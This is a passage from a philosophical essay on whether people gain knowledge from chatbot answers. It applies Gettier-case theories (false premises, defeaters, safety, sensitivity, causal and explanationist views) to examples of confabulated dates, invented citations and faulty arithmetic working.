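The chatbot user resembles the doctor's listener. The user has seen dozens of correct answers and assumes that something accounts for them, such as records the model has retained or looked up, and that the same thing accounts for "1931". If the model invented the date, the second assumption is false, and the user has relied on a falsehood without noticing any reasoning.

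If the unstated premise claims too much, this view rules out knowledge that people seem to have. In a 1968 passage quoted in LibreTexts' *Testimony*, Harman says that a hearer who accepts an eyewitness's word infers first that the witness believes what they say, and then that they believe it because they saw it happen. If models have no beliefs, the first conclusion would be false for every chatbot answer, and on this view nobody could learn anything from one. It would also be false for Lackey's creationist schoolteacher, whose pupils do seem to learn about evolution. The premise that the model looked the answer up also claims too much. A model with no search tool may have retained the bridge's date from training, and a user who wrongly imagines it searching an archive can still learn the date from it.

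In an example from Harman, a man sees a barometer falling and concludes that it will rain. He thinks that an increase in gravity pulls down first the mercury and then the rain. But he also accepts a weaker explanation, that falling barometers normally go with rain, which is true and enough to support his conclusion. Harman thinks the man knows that it will rain. If the barometer is broken and leaking mercury, and rain follows by coincidence, even the weaker explanation is false on this occasion and the man does not know. Similarly, a user who wrongly thinks the model searched for a date can rely on the weaker belief that the model got the date from somewhere. That belief is true if the model reproduced the date from its training data and false if it confabulated the date.

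With the premise weakened in this way, the view easily handles the reference case. The user assumes that "Marsh (1998)" derives, by some route, from a record of Marsh's paper. That assumption is false, and it is essential because without it the user has almost no reason to think the paper exists, since a plausible title is easy to make up.

In the guess case, the user's belief rests on the false premise that the model knows this person's birthday or, for anyone who doubts that models know things, that the model has retained it. The user has no other reason to believe that the birthday is 15 June. The premise would be false even if the model gave the same date every time, because the premise is about where the date came from.

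It's unclear whether users really make the inference, which is a problem for this view. Harman acknowledges that he worked backwards, looking for principles of inference that would explain Gettier cases when combined with his condition on false conclusions. The unstated premises therefore can't be independent evidence for the condition. A philosopher who is free to add them can find a false one in any case that doesn't look like knowledge.

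The view has some independent support, since most users would stop believing "1931" if they learned that the model had invented it. But a belief can depend on something that the believer never inferred. Drivers who learned that their fuel gauge was disconnected would stop trusting it, even if they had never reasoned about the wiring.

### Knowledge from a wrong count

Some false premises also seem to produce knowledge. In Ted Warfield's 2005 example, a speaker counts 53 people at a talk and concludes that 100 handouts will be enough. The speaker has counted one person twice, and only 52 people are there. The premise is false, but the speaker still seems to know that there are enough handouts.

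Peter Klein has a similar example, which *Epistemic Luck* discusses. A professor remembers his secretary telling him on Friday that he has an appointment on Monday. He does have the appointment, but the secretary told him on Thursday. To rule out the reply that the professor's real premise is just "my secretary told me", Klein adds that the secretary was ill from Monday to Wednesday, and that the professor has forgotten stopping by on Thursday and is confident that he didn't. If he gave up the belief about Friday, he would no longer believe that the secretary had told him at all. Klein holds that he knows about the appointment anyway. The false belief is useful because it entails a truth, that the secretary told him, which supports the same conclusion. The professor's evidence for the false belief also supports that truth.

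Montminy's *Knowledge Despite Falsehood* (2014) accepts that people in such examples have knowledge, but denies that the falsehood is essential to it. The speaker's count also supports the true claim that about 53 people are present, and that claim is enough for knowledge. Luzzi (2019), in *Inferential Knowledge from Falsehood*, defends Warfield's examples against this reply. The reply seems more convincing for the handouts than for the appointment. The speaker would readily fall back on "about 53", whereas the professor, as Klein describes him, has no true belief about being told of the appointment that he would keep if he stopped believing he was told on Friday.

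Chatbots can produce the same kind of example. Suppose an organiser wants to print a leaflet for everyone in a village and asks a chatbot how many people live there. It answers 412, so she prints 500. The true figure is 409. She seems to know that 500 leaflets are enough if the model retained 412 from a slightly outdated census, but not if it made the number up. Her stated premise, that 412 people live in the village, is false in both cases. Her unstated premise, that the number came from a count, is false only in the second. A defender of the view therefore has to say that this falsehood matters and the error of three people does not.

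Klein's conditions alone don't make that distinction. Suppose the organiser believes that the model looked up the population and reported 412. This entails that the model reported 412, which is true. Given the chatbot's good record, the report supports her conclusion that 500 leaflets are enough. Her false belief therefore seems to qualify as useful even if the model invented the number. Klein could reply that the invention undermines this support, but that reply relies on a different condition, which he had defended years earlier.

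### Adding the truth to the evidence

On this second version of the view, a person lacks knowledge if some truth, called a defeater, would destroy their justification when added to their evidence. Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson developed the idea in 1969, defining knowledge as undefeated justified true belief, except for basic knowledge, which doesn't rest on further evidence. They took no position on whether anyone has basic knowledge.

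If Smith's evidence also included the truth that Jones doesn't own a Ford, he would no longer have any reason to believe the Barcelona sentence. In the café case, he would still have a good reason, because he can see Brown. This test separates essential falsehoods from idle ones without reconstructing Smith's reasoning.

For the three cases involving chatbots, the obvious defeater is "the model made this up". Without it, the user has a specific date, citation or number from a chatbot with a good record. Once it is added, that record gives the user no reason to trust this answer. The test also gives the right result in both versions of the leaflet case. If the model retained the census figure, adding the truth that 409 people live in the village only strengthens the organiser's case for 500 leaflets. If the model invented the figure, adding that fact leaves her with no reason to think 500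 is enough. The test does not require the user to have inferred anything about the model, so it avoids the main difficulty with unstated premises.

A defeater prevents a justified true belief from being knowledge while the person is unaware of the defeater. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Lehrer & Paxson's "Knowledge"* (2013) distinguishes defeaters from "overriders", which are the same facts once the person has learned them. A user who never finds out that the model invented the date keeps their justification but lacks knowledge. If they do find out, they lose the justification too, and so are no longer in a Gettier case.

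The test can also apply to part of an answer. Suppose the model had retained Marsh's name and the paper's title but guessed the year. The fact that the model guessed the year would defeat the user's reason for believing that the paper appeared in 1998, but not their reason for believing that Marsh wrote it. Paulson (2023), in *First-Class and Coach-Class Knowledge*, describes a range of cases in which being right is somewhat accidental, but less so than in a Gettier case, because the person's reasons are undefeated only with qualifications. A partly retained citation seems likely to be one of these cases.

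### Tom Grabit's mother

The simple version of the test fails, as Lehrer and Paxson themselves pointed out. A professor sees Tom Grabit, a student he knows well, steal a library book by hiding it under his coat. Unknown to the professor, Tom's mother has said that Tom was thousands of miles away and that his identical twin, John, was in the library. Adding the fact that she said this to the professor's evidence would destroy his justification. But she is a pathological liar, and John doesn't exist. The professor saw the theft, and it's hard to believe that her lie keeps him from knowing about it.

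The same thing could happen to someone using a chatbot. Suppose the model has retained the footbridge's date and reports it correctly. That morning, a newspaper confused the chatbot with another company's product and reported that it invents its dates for bridges. The user hasn't seen the report. Learning of it, and nothing else, would destroy their justification, but a journalist's mistake seems a poor reason to deny that the user knows the date.

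Lehrer and Paxson responded that a truth counts as a defeater only if the person was justified in believing it to be false. The professor had no evidence either way about what Tom's mother had said, so her statement doesn't count. The newspaper report doesn't count either, because the user had no view about that day's news. But a user with a long record of checked answers was justified in thinking that the model had not made up the date, so "The model made this up" still counts.

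The restriction needed a further clause to handle compound statements. Suppose the professor has good reason to believe, wrongly, that he was born in Miami. The statement "I was not born in Miami, and Tom's mother said that Tom was far away" is true, and the professor is justified in believing it false because of the part about Miami. But the part about the mother destroys the justification for his belief about Tom. Lehrer and Paxson therefore required that the person also be justified in believing false any consequence of the statement that would destroy the justification. The professor is not justified in believing that the part about the mother is false, so the compound fails this requirement.

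*Epistemic Luck* argues that the restriction now excludes too much. John Lock checks three times that his front door is locked before going to work. At eleven he correctly believes it is still locked. But his wife, who usually forgets to lock up, came home at half past ten, unlocked it, and happened to lock it again when she left. John doesn't seem to know that the door is locked. Yet he had no evidence about whether his wife had come home, so under the restriction the truth that she unlocked the door doesn't count as a defeater.

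Lehrer and Paxson may be able to answer this by choosing a different truth. John was presumably justified in believing that the door had stayed locked since he left, but it had not. Whether the test works then depends on how the mishap is described. A chatbot user may have no view on whether a company's database was offline at half past ten, but may be well justified in believing, falsely, that the model had some record to draw on.

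Another approach is to discount a defeater if a further truth would defeat it. Hauptli quotes an example from Jack Crumley in which a priest marries a couple while, unknown to the guests, the local bishop has gone mad and denounced the priest as a fraud. Learning of the denunciation would give the guests reason to doubt the marriage, but learning that the bishop was mad would remove that reason. Similarly, learning that the newspaper had confused two chatbots would cancel the effect of its report.

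This approach works only if the further truth restores the *original* justification. If the model invented "1931" and we add the truth that the city archive gives the same date, the user is justified again, but by the archive. The chatbot's past accuracy is still no reason to trust this answer. If any new support could cancel a defeater, every Gettier case would count as knowledge, because the belief in such a case is true and one could always add the facts that make it true.

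Harman judges some of these examples differently. In his version, Tom's mother lies in her testimony to a university judicial council. Harman thinks the detective who saw the theft doesn't know that Tom did it if nobody on the council knows she is lying, but does know if the council knows she is a pathological liar. In another of his examples, Jill reads an accurate newspaper story about a leader's assassination while everyone else has heard a false denial on television. He thinks she doesn't know that the leader is dead, but would know if a saboteur had cut the wire before the denial was broadcast.

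If Harman is right, a user's knowledge of when a footbridge opened could depend on how widely a mistaken newspaper story had spread. This is strange for an account of why a belief is true only by luck, since the story doesn't change how the chatbot got the date. In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, another selection of his work, Harman makes his original principle cover such cases by adding "there is no undermining evidence" to what a person infers. Any undermining evidence then makes one of the person's own conclusions false. But this doesn't settle which evidence counts as undermining, and Harman admits he finds it hard to state a principle that separates his pairs of examples.

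### Two readers of the same bad working

The derivation case is harder for both versions because the user may or may not have relied on the working. Suppose two users ask a chatbot to simplify 16/64, and both receive the answer 1/4 with the explanation that the sixes cancel. One user accepts the explanation, while the other reads only the answer. Neither checks that four times 16 is 64, which would let them know the answer regardless of what the chatbot did.

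The user who follows the working accepts the false rule that shared digits can be cancelled. If this rule is the user's only reason for believing the answer, the case closely resembles Smith's inference from the Ford, with no need to look for an unstated premise. The user who skips the working assumes only that the model had a sound basis for its answer, which is false if cancelling the sixes produced it. Neither user then has knowledge, which seems right.

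If the model remembered 1/4 from training and added the bad explanation afterwards, the user who skipped the working has assumed something true and seems to know the answer. The user who read the working carefully still relies on a false rule, and so appears to be worse off for having taken more trouble. Harman's barometer example suggests that if the careful reader also trusts the chatbot and would have accepted "1/4" without an explanation, the belief does not depend on the false rule, and this user knows the answer too. Only a reader who believes the answer solely because of the explanation would lack knowledge.

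The defeat version gives the same results. Learning that the explanation is wrong would destroy both users' justification, since a bad explanation is a reason to doubt the answer that comes with it. But if the model remembered the answer, learning that as well would restore the justification of a user who relied on the chatbot's record, so for that user the defeater was misleading. It would not restore the justification of a user who relied only on the rule. If cancelling the sixes produced the answer, no further truth would restore either user's justification.

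The view therefore explains the reference and guess cases well, because in each the user's only reason to believe the answer depends on a source that doesn't exist. It also explains why someone convinced by the cancelled sixes doesn't know that 16/64 is 1/4. But if a user ignores the working, a false line in it isn't enough to show that anything is wrong with the belief. We would first need to know whether that line influenced the model's answer.

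## The view that the belief could easily have been false

Another account explains Gettier cases by how easily the user could have ended up believing something false, rather than by what the user inferred or which line of the working mattered. Someone who glances at a stopped clock during the one minute when it is right would have been wrong a few minutes earlier or later. A user who believes an invented date that happens to be correct is in a similar position, since the model could just as easily have produced another date.

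### Safety and sensitivity

Philosophers call the condition that these beliefs fail "safety". They state it in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have gone. A world is close if it differs only slightly from the actual one. A common version of the condition runs as follows:

A belief is safe if and only if, in nearly all close possible worlds where the person forms a belief by the same method, the belief formed is true.

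If knowledge requires safety, an unsafe belief is not knowledge, however good its justification. Worlds in which the user forms no belief don't matter, so it makes no difference that the user might have closed the laptop before the answer appeared. Remote worlds don't matter either, so a belief can be safe even though some far-fetched deception would have made it false. Safety is therefore a much weaker requirement than justification that guarantees truth.

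The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares the three main sources of the condition. Ernest Sosa proposed in 1999 that a belief is safe if, were the person to hold it, it would be true. Timothy Williamson wrote in 2000 that someone who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. Pritchard, in a 2005 book, derived his version from an analysis of luck, which counts an event as lucky if it happens in the actual world but not in a wide class of close possible worlds with the same starting conditions.

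These versions differ in ways that matter for chatbots. Sosa and Williamson allow no false belief in any close world, while Pritchard allows a few in worlds that are close but not very close. Sosa considers only worlds where the person believes the same proposition as in the actual world, whereas Williamson also considers similar propositions. Williamson thinks that whether two cases are similar enough depends partly on whether we would say the person knows, so he does not offer safety as a test that someone could apply without already having a view about what counts as knowledge.

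The main rival condition is sensitivity, which Robert Nozick defended in 1981. It requires that if the belief were false, the believer would not hold it by the same method. The belief in the guess case is not sensitive. If the person had been born on 16 June, the model, which retained nothing about the date, would still have answered "15 June", and the user would still have believed it. If the model had retained the birthday, the belief would be sensitive, because the training text would have given the other date had the birthday been different. But sensitivity rules out some apparent knowledge. In an example of Sosa's, a resident drops a bag down a well-kept rubbish chute and believes that it will soon be in the basement. She seems to know this, yet she would have believed the same thing if the bag had snagged. Her belief is safe if the bag could not easily have snagged. Nozick also accepted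 that sensitivity cannot apply to arithmetic, since there is no possible world in which 16/64 is not 1/4.

### Pritchard's argument about chatbots

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard uses safety to argue that nobody gains knowledge just by trusting a chatbot. His argument has four premises:

1. It is appropriate to trust something only if it could not easily let one down.
2. A source can be right nearly all the time and still be one that could easily be wrong.
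3. If a belief could easily have been false, it is not knowledge.
4. Chatbots are generally right, but could easily be wrong.

The claim about knowledge needs only the last two premises. The first is there to show that chatbots are untrustworthy as well.

Pritchard supports the first premise with everyday examples. A person hanging off the side of a penthouse is not safe from a fatal fall, even if they hold on, whereas a person watching television inside is. A car that barely splutters into life each morning isn't trustworthy, even if it has started every time so far. Pritchard distinguishes trust in objects, such as cars and parachutes, from trust in people, who can betray it. He thinks chatbots have no beliefs to be sincere about, so he concludes that they can be candidates only for the kind of trust people place in objects.

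For the second premise, he describes a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail even when it opens. It is statistically reliable, but no sensible person would trust it. The example is weak evidence for the premise, because a 1% chance of death is reason enough to refuse the parachute, whether or not it nearly fails on the other jumps.

A lottery example shows more clearly how safety differs from probability. Suppose a ticket holder concludes from the enormous odds against winning that the ticket has lost. The belief is true and was almost certain to be true, but Pritchard thinks the holder does not know it, because it would have been false if a few balls had fallen differently. Someone who reads the winning numbers in a respected newspaper does know that the ticket has lost. Newspapers occasionally misprint numbers, perhaps more often than any one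 ticket wins, but they take care over lottery results, so Pritchard thinks a misprint could not easily have happened. He adds that anyone would be appalled if a friend tore up their ticket after considering only the odds.

The fourth premise is about how models work. According to Pritchard, a model that invents a source is not trying to be accurate, as a mistaken expert is, or to conceal the truth, as a liar is. He calls this "epistemic indifference", a phrase he borrows from Johan Fredrikzon. He thinks that models give true answers by default because they have learned to imitate human experts, but that nothing in this process prevents them from giving wildly false ones.

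Pritchard qualifies this in *AI and Bullshit* (2026), arguing that people who are indifferent to the truth care more about something else, such as impressing their listeners, whereas a model has no motives and "doesn't even rise to the level of indifference". The premise can survive this change if it concerns how models produce answers. Pritchard now relies mainly on the point that models learn from what people have written about the world and not from the world itself. But that is also true of a historian who has learned about the footbridge entirely from archives. The historian's belief is safe because the record controls what the historian believes, and the same could be true of a model that has retained the record.

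Pritchard limits his conclusion to present generative systems and to users who rely solely on the output. On his view, users who check what they read can still gain knowledge, but the kind of check matters. Careful reading may expose the cancelled sixes in 16/64, but it can't reveal that "1931" is invented, because a date the model had retained would look the same. The user has to check the date against a source such as the city archive.

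### Lottery tickets and rubbish chutes

The lottery example is the strongest support for Pritchard's distinction between safety and reliability, but defenders of safety disagree about it. Zhao (2020), in *How to Play the Lottery Safely?*, sets out a dilemma that goes back to the philosopher John Greco. If a safe belief must be true in all close worlds, the ticket holder does not know that the ticket has lost, but the resident also does not know that the rubbish will reach the basement, because bags occasionally snag. If a safe belief need only be true in most close worlds, the resident knows, but so does the ticket holder.

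Pritchard answers by giving more weight to the closest worlds. A safe belief must be true in all the very close worlds and in most of the others. He considers the world in which the ticket wins very close, because only a few balls need to fall differently. The world in which a bag snags in a well-kept chute is further away, because many details would have to change.

Zhao tests this with a lottery in which a machine draws three balls from a hundred. A woman holds a ticket that includes number 13 and believes, from the odds alone, that she will lose. Later, an odd chemical effect makes ball 13 swell so much that it can't leave the machine. For her to win, someone would now have to open the machine, notice the swollen ball and fix it before the draw. The world in which she wins is no longer very close, so her belief has become safe. On Pritchard's version, she and everyone else with a 13 may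 now know that they will lose, while the other players still don't. Yet all the players reasoned in the same way, and none has heard about the ball. Zhao concludes that the difference between the lottery and the rubbish chute is not one of closeness.

In 2015, Sosa took the other side of the dilemma, accepting that truth in most close worlds is enough and that the ticket holder knows. He suggested that people think otherwise because they confuse safety with sensitivity. The belief is not sensitive, since the holder would have reasoned the same way if the ticket had been a winner. Zhao replies that the resident's belief about the rubbish isn't sensitive either, yet hardly anyone denies that she knows. In *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries*, Zhao and Baumann (2020) argue that the problem threatens every current account on which a belief must stay true across close possibilities.

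If Sosa is right, the lottery case does not show that high reliability is not enough for knowledge, and someone could gain knowledge by trusting a chatbot that is nearly always right. This would undermine Pritchard's general conclusion, but it would not turn belief in a confabulated answer into knowledge. When a model picks a birthday at random, its answer is false in most close worlds, so the user's belief is unsafe on every version of the safety condition that counts the other answers the model could have given.

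The dilemma also affects answers that a model has retained. Many chatbots choose each word at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. Suppose a model has retained the footbridge's date and gives "1931" a probability of 99.9%, with the rest spread over other years. A false answer would have required only a different random number, which is as small a change as a different lottery ball. By Pritchard's reasoning, a user who is told "1931" does not know when the bridge opened. If the company sets the same chatbot always to choose the most probable word, a false answer would require a larger change, and the user may know. But the model has retained the same record in both cases. A printed guide with one misprint in every thousand dates would have the same error rate, and most people would say that its readers learn the dates from it.

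Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, separates safety from probability altogether. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of his reasoning, a person who is safe from being shot by X, by Y, by Z and by everyone else is safe from being shot, but several small risks can add up to a large one. Williamson therefore takes safety to mean that the bad outcome occurs in no close world, however probable it is.

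If a user compiles 1,000 answers from a chatbot, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 37% (0.999^1,000). The collection probably contains an error. But if it happens to contain none, and none of the answers is false in any close world, then on Williamson's view the user can know that the whole collection is correct. Williamson accepts that people can know some truths that were objectively improbable. Others may take this as a reason to think that closeness depends more on probability than he allows.

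### Pritchard's claims about how models behave

Unlike the dispute about lotteries, the premise that chatbots could easily be wrong is partly empirical. Pritchard does not report tests of any particular model, but his claim that models fabricate sources is well supported, for example by the invented citations in papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. His evidence that models don't see images as people do is weaker. He says that changing a few pixels, too slightly for a person to notice, can make a model describe a picture completely wrongly. But the work he cites is poor evidence about a chatbot in 2026, because it dates from 2019 and concerns image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories.

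He also takes models' readiness to withdraw false statements as a sign that they weren't aiming at accuracy. He cites no measurements of this readiness, and even if current models have it, it supports his conclusion less than he suggests, because its significance depends on what happens when a user challenges a correct answer. If the model withdraws that answer just as readily, it is deferring to the user, which tells us little about how it arrived at either answer. If it withdraws false answers but keeps true ones, something in the model distinguishes between them, which counts against indifference.

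Tests of when models decline to answer provide more direct evidence about the premise. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined far more questions than o4-mini and made far fewer errors. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested also made fewer errors when they withheld inconsistent answers. Both results suggest that a model's readiness to answer can depend on how likely its answer is to be right, though neither shows that models care about truth. Errors remained common, and all these models have successors, so the results don't establish how easily a current model goes wrong.

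How easily a chatbot could be wrong also depends on the question. A model may readily invent a date for a minor footbridge, but much more would have to go wrong for it to misstate the year the Second World War ended. To reach a conclusion about every answer, Pritchard has to treat them all as having the same basis, namely that they come from generative AI.

### Other answers the model could have given

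In the guess case, the model could easily have given 14 June or 3 March, and the user would have believed that instead. Nearly all the beliefs the user could have formed by the same method are false, so the belief about 15 June is unsafe. In the reference case, a slightly different choice of surname, year or title would have produced a citation to a paper that doesn't exist. If the model had retained Marsh's name and the paper's title, and picked the year from five equally plausible ones, the user's belief about the year would be true in about one in five of the close worlds, while the belief that Marsh wrote the paper would be true in nearly all of them.

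These verdicts depend on counting beliefs other than the one the user holds. Sosa's formula applies only to worlds in which the user believes that the footbridge opened in 1931. The bridge did open in 1931, and if nothing about its construction could easily have gone differently, it opened in 1931 in all those worlds too. The belief is then safe, even though the model invented the date. If bad weather had nearly delayed the builders until 1932, the same belief would be unsafe. But whether a chatbot user knows the date does not seem to depend on how close the builders came to finishing late.

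*Global Safety* makes the same point with an example from Greco. Fred is colour-blind and believes the frog in front of him is green. Because of how the local frogs evolved, every frog he could easily have met is green, so his belief is true in all the close worlds where he holds it. He doesn't know the frog is green, since he can't tell green from red. The remedy is to widen the condition to cover any belief the person could easily have formed in the same way, including Fred's belief that some red object is green. Pritchard adopted a version of this wider condition in 2012.

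### Why 16/64 is a harder case

The derivation case needs the wider condition most. Since 16/64 equals 1/4 in every possible world, nobody could believe this and be wrong. If safety depends on that belief alone, the belief is safe however the user came to hold it, even by tossing a coin.

*Global Safety* describes a woman, Paige, who works out 12 × 13 on a broken calculator that produces numbers at random. It happens to display 156, which is correct. Paige does not know the answer, though her belief could not have been false. Her belief is unsafe on the wider condition, because the calculator could easily have displayed 146 and she would have believed it.

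A model that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes is different, because it isn't random. If it always strikes out a shared digit, it will give the same correct answer every time, so resampling (asking the same question repeatedly) would never produce a false one. The same is true of the chatbot that gives 1 January for every unknown birthday, when the user asks about someone born that day. Both methods give false answers only to other questions, so whether the belief could easily have been false depends on which questions count as close.

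Cancelling digits worked for only four of the 324 fractions counted earlier. Suppose a model cancels digits in exactly those 324 fractions and handles all others correctly.

| Questions that count as close | Fractions | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/64 only | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Fractions from 16/61 to 16/69 | 9 | 8 | 89% |
| All fractions of the form used in the trick | 324 | 320 | 99% |
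| All fractions below 1 with two-digit numbers on top and bottom | 4,005 | 320 | 8% |

If only 16/64 counts, the belief is trivially safe, which the repair was meant to avoid. The belief is clearly unsafe if either the nine fractions that begin like 16/64 or the full 324 count. If all 4,005 fractions count, the error rate is 8%, which is too high if safety requires truth in all close worlds, but not if it requires truth only in most. Pritchard's weighted version would make the belief unsafe if asking about 16/65 is very close to asking about 16/64, and it seems to be, since a user could mistype one digit.

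A defender of safety therefore needs a principle for choosing the questions. Williamson includes only propositions that are close to the one believed and rest on a similar basis. *Global Safety* objects that he does not explain what makes two propositions close. Closeness can't mean that one could easily have been true in place of the other, because "12 × 13 = 146" is false in every possible world. The paper proposes instead to count beliefs that belong to the person's subject of inquiry and come from the same competent method. But a user might be inquiring into the value of 16/64 or into how to simplify fractions. If the model always cancels shared digits, the user's belief that 16/64 = 1/4 would be safe in the first inquiry and unsafe in the second.

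If the model remembered 1/4 and added the bad explanation afterwards, a user who read only the answer used a method that would also have worked for 16/65. A user who was convinced by the explanation has learned to cancel digits and would get 16/65 wrong without the chatbot's help. Safety can therefore distinguish these users without an account of which premises are essential. It still requires an account of which method each user relied on, and for someone who both trusts the chatbot and accepts its explanation, that is no easier to settle than which premises are essential.

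Even a belief that is safe in the wider sense may not be knowledge. Pritchard now also requires that the person's ability play a part, partly because of examples such as a broken thermometer whose readings are always right because a hidden helper adjusts the room to match them. 3:16 AM's *A Landscape of Tensions* reports an objection by the philosopher John Hawthorne to adding a condition of rationality or justification. Suppose a user believes on a hunch that the city has more than one footbridge, and this could not easily have been false. The user also has a justified but unsafe belief in the invented date, and infers "Either the city has more than one footbridge or this one opened in 1931". The sentence is safe because of its first half and justified because of its second, but the user does not seem to know it on these grounds. Gettier's Barcelona sentence is likewise true because of one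 half and justified because of the other.

### Knowledge that could easily have been error

Other critics argue that people can know things even when their beliefs are unsafe. Juan Comesaña gave an example in 2005. Andy is holding a Halloween party at a hard-to-find house, so he has Judy stand at a crossroads and direct everyone down the left-hand road. He doesn't want Michael to come. If Judy sees Michael, she is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house down the other road. A guest seriously considers dressing up as Michael, decides against it, and gets directions from Judy. The guest seems to know where the party is, but could easily have received the same directions and been wrong.

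In 2009, Christoph Kelp described a variation on Russell's clock. An enemy wants Russell to believe that it is 8:22 when he comes downstairs, and will set the grandfather clock to 8:22 if he comes down at any other time. Russell happens to come down at 8:22, so the enemy does nothing. Russell reads the right time off a working clock and seems to know it. But if he had stayed in bed a minute longer, he would have read "8:22" and been wrong.

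Bogardus (2012), in *Knowledge Under Threat*, agrees that these people have knowledge but denies that their beliefs are unsafe. By the time the guest speaks to Judy, the guest has dropped the idea of the disguise and the danger is over. Bogardus compares this to someone who finds a gas mask just before poisonous gas fills the room. That person was nearly killed but can breathe safely with the mask on.

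Timing matters in the same way for the Soundslice feature that ChatGPT described before it existed. The company could easily have decided not to build the feature, but once it was available, a user who believed ChatGPT's description could no longer easily have been wrong about it. On Bogardus's reading, that belief may be safe even though ChatGPT had no source for what it said, unless we also count the false beliefs the user might have formed if ChatGPT had invented a different feature.

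Bogardus then offers an example in which the danger is still present. The world's most accurate clock hangs in Smith's office, and someone has left a radioactive isotope near it. The isotope will decay at any moment, and when it does the clock will freeze at 8:22. Smith arrives between 8:20 and 8:25 each morning. Today she arrives at 8:22, before the isotope has decayed, and reads the correct time. Bogardus thinks she obviously knows the time, since the clock is working perfectly. Yet in a great many close worlds the clock has already frozen, and she reads "8:22" at some other time.

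A defender of safety could deny that Smith knows the time. Williamson could instead accept that Smith knows, because he lets our judgments about knowledge help decide which cases are similar. If Smith knows, the worlds with a frozen clock are not similar enough to matter. Bogardus sets Williamson's version aside because it rules out counterexamples from the start.

Pritchard accepts that Smith knows but argues that her belief is safe. In a 2016 reply that *Global Safety* quotes, he says that we must keep the actual basis of her belief fixed, and she formed it by consulting a reliable, unaffected clock. A frozen clock would be a different basis, so worlds where she consults one don't count. *Global Safety* replies with a man who takes his temperature with a thermometer he picked at random from a box, not knowing that it is the only one that works. He doesn't seem to know his temperature, because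 he could easily have picked a broken one. Yet if we keep *this working thermometer* fixed as his basis, his belief is safe.

Pritchard's reply also conflicts with his argument about chatbots. Suppose a model has retained the date of the footbridge and reports it correctly. If Smith's basis is a working clock, then the user's basis is a model that has a record of this bridge. The user's belief is true in nearly all the close worlds where the model still has that record, so it is safe and could be knowledge. To deny this, Pritchard must describe the user's basis more broadly, as trusting generative AI. But on a similarly broad description, Smith's basis is trusting a clock that may already have stopped, and she doesn't know the time. He could answer that models invent things in their ordinary operation, while the isotope interferes with the clock from outside. That difference is real, but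 it concerns why the source is right, whereas safety depends on how easily the source could have been wrong.

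## The view that the truth is not explained by the facts or by competence

A working clock and a stopped one can show the same time for different reasons. Some philosophers think this kind of difference decides whether a person has knowledge. On one account, people know something only if they believe it because it is true. On another, they know it only if they got it right through ability. On both accounts, a user lacks knowledge if they believe a claim that a language model made up and that happens to be true, but the two accounts give different results in some more unusual cases.

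### From a published paper to a user's belief

Goldman (1967), in *A Causal Theory of Knowing*, proposed that a person knows a fact if and only if the right sort of causal connection links the fact to their belief in it. *Epistemic Luck* lists the connections he accepted: perception, memory, causal chains that the person reconstructs through warranted inferences, and combinations of these. Gettier's Smith has no such connection, because Brown's being in Barcelona played no part in causing Smith's belief that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona.

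A user who relies on a remembered answer can meet this condition. Suppose the model's training text did include references to Marsh's paper on footbridges. The causes then run as follows:

1. Marsh publishes the paper in 1998.
2. Other authors cite it, and library catalogues list it.
3. Copies of these references enter the model's training text.
4. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that Marsh's name, the title and the year become probable together.
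5. The user asks about footbridges and injuries, and the model outputs the citation.
6. The user reads it and believes that the paper exists.

A rough idea that the citation derives from the paper is presumably enough. Few users could describe step 4, just as few readers of a printed bibliography could say how its compilers worked.

In the reference case, the model outputs the same words, but nothing about Marsh's paper ever reached the training text. The causes of the output include thousands of other papers from which the model learned what a citation looks like, but not Marsh's. In the guess case, the person's birth on 15 June may have left a line in the training text, but the model retained nothing from it, so the chain ends at step 4 at the latest. A user can also break the chain by typing "North Footbridge" by mistake, in which case the South Footbridge's opening has no influence on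 the answer.

Sometimes a causal chain leads to the belief, but it starts from a different fact than the one that makes the belief true. *Epistemic Luck* describes an example by William Harper in which Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and Jones does. At noon a bomb destroys the car, and at the same moment Jones wins a different Ford in the state lottery. An hour later Smith's belief is still true, but the new car did nothing to produce it.

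The same thing could happen with a chatbot whose training text is two years old. The model outputs that the city has four footbridges because there were four when the text was written. Since then, a flood has destroyed one and the city has opened another. The model has not confabulated, yet the user doesn't seem to know that there are four. Bogardus and Perrin (2020), in *Knowledge is Believing Something Because It's True*, describe Russell's stopped clock in similar terms. The clock reads 8:22 because it was 8:22 when the clock stopped, not because it is 8:22 now.

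However, a causal connection doesn't seem to be enough for knowledge. *Epistemic Luck* rejects Goldman's theory because of the fake barn case, in which the one real barn causes the driver's belief in the normal way. It is also hard to say which connections are of the right sort. Suppose dozens of later papers borrowed the phrase "and Pedestrian Injuries" from the title of Marsh's paper. The training text contains these later papers but no mention of Marsh's own. The model then combines the phrase with a common surname and a plausible year. Marsh's paper is one cause of the resulting citation, but the model still invented the citation.

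### Believing something because it is true

Bogardus and Perrin defend explanationism, the view that a person knows something if and only if its truth plays a crucial part in explaining why the person believes it. A causal connection between the fact and the belief is not enough. Alan Goldman (not Alvin Goldman, who proposed the causal theory) defended an earlier version of explanationism in 1984.

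Bogardus and Perrin decide what counts as crucial by adapting a test that the philosopher Michael Strevens designed for scientific explanations. One starts with everything that helps explain the belief, then drops or blurs details for as long as the explanation still works. Whatever has to stay is a difference-maker, and the truth of the belief must be one of these.

If the model remembered Marsh's paper, we can explain its citation without naming any particular website. Bogardus and Perrin would say that a full explanation must still mention the paper, even though the references in the training text were enough to make the model produce the citation. They give the example of a man who shows his wife a cheque for $50,000 and, when she asks where it came from, answers "The mailbox." Saying that the citation came from the training text is similarly unhelpful, since it omits the reason the references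 were there, which is that Marsh published the paper.

The test gives a different result for the fashionable title. A full explanation mentions that somebody started the fashion, but it would work just as well if that person had been called Okafor and had published in 1985. The user believes that it was Marsh in 1998, and that fact makes no difference to the explanation. The result is less definite for a partly remembered citation. If the model had retained only that the paper appeared in the late 1990s, the true date explains why its output was a year between 1995 and 1999, but not why it was 1998.

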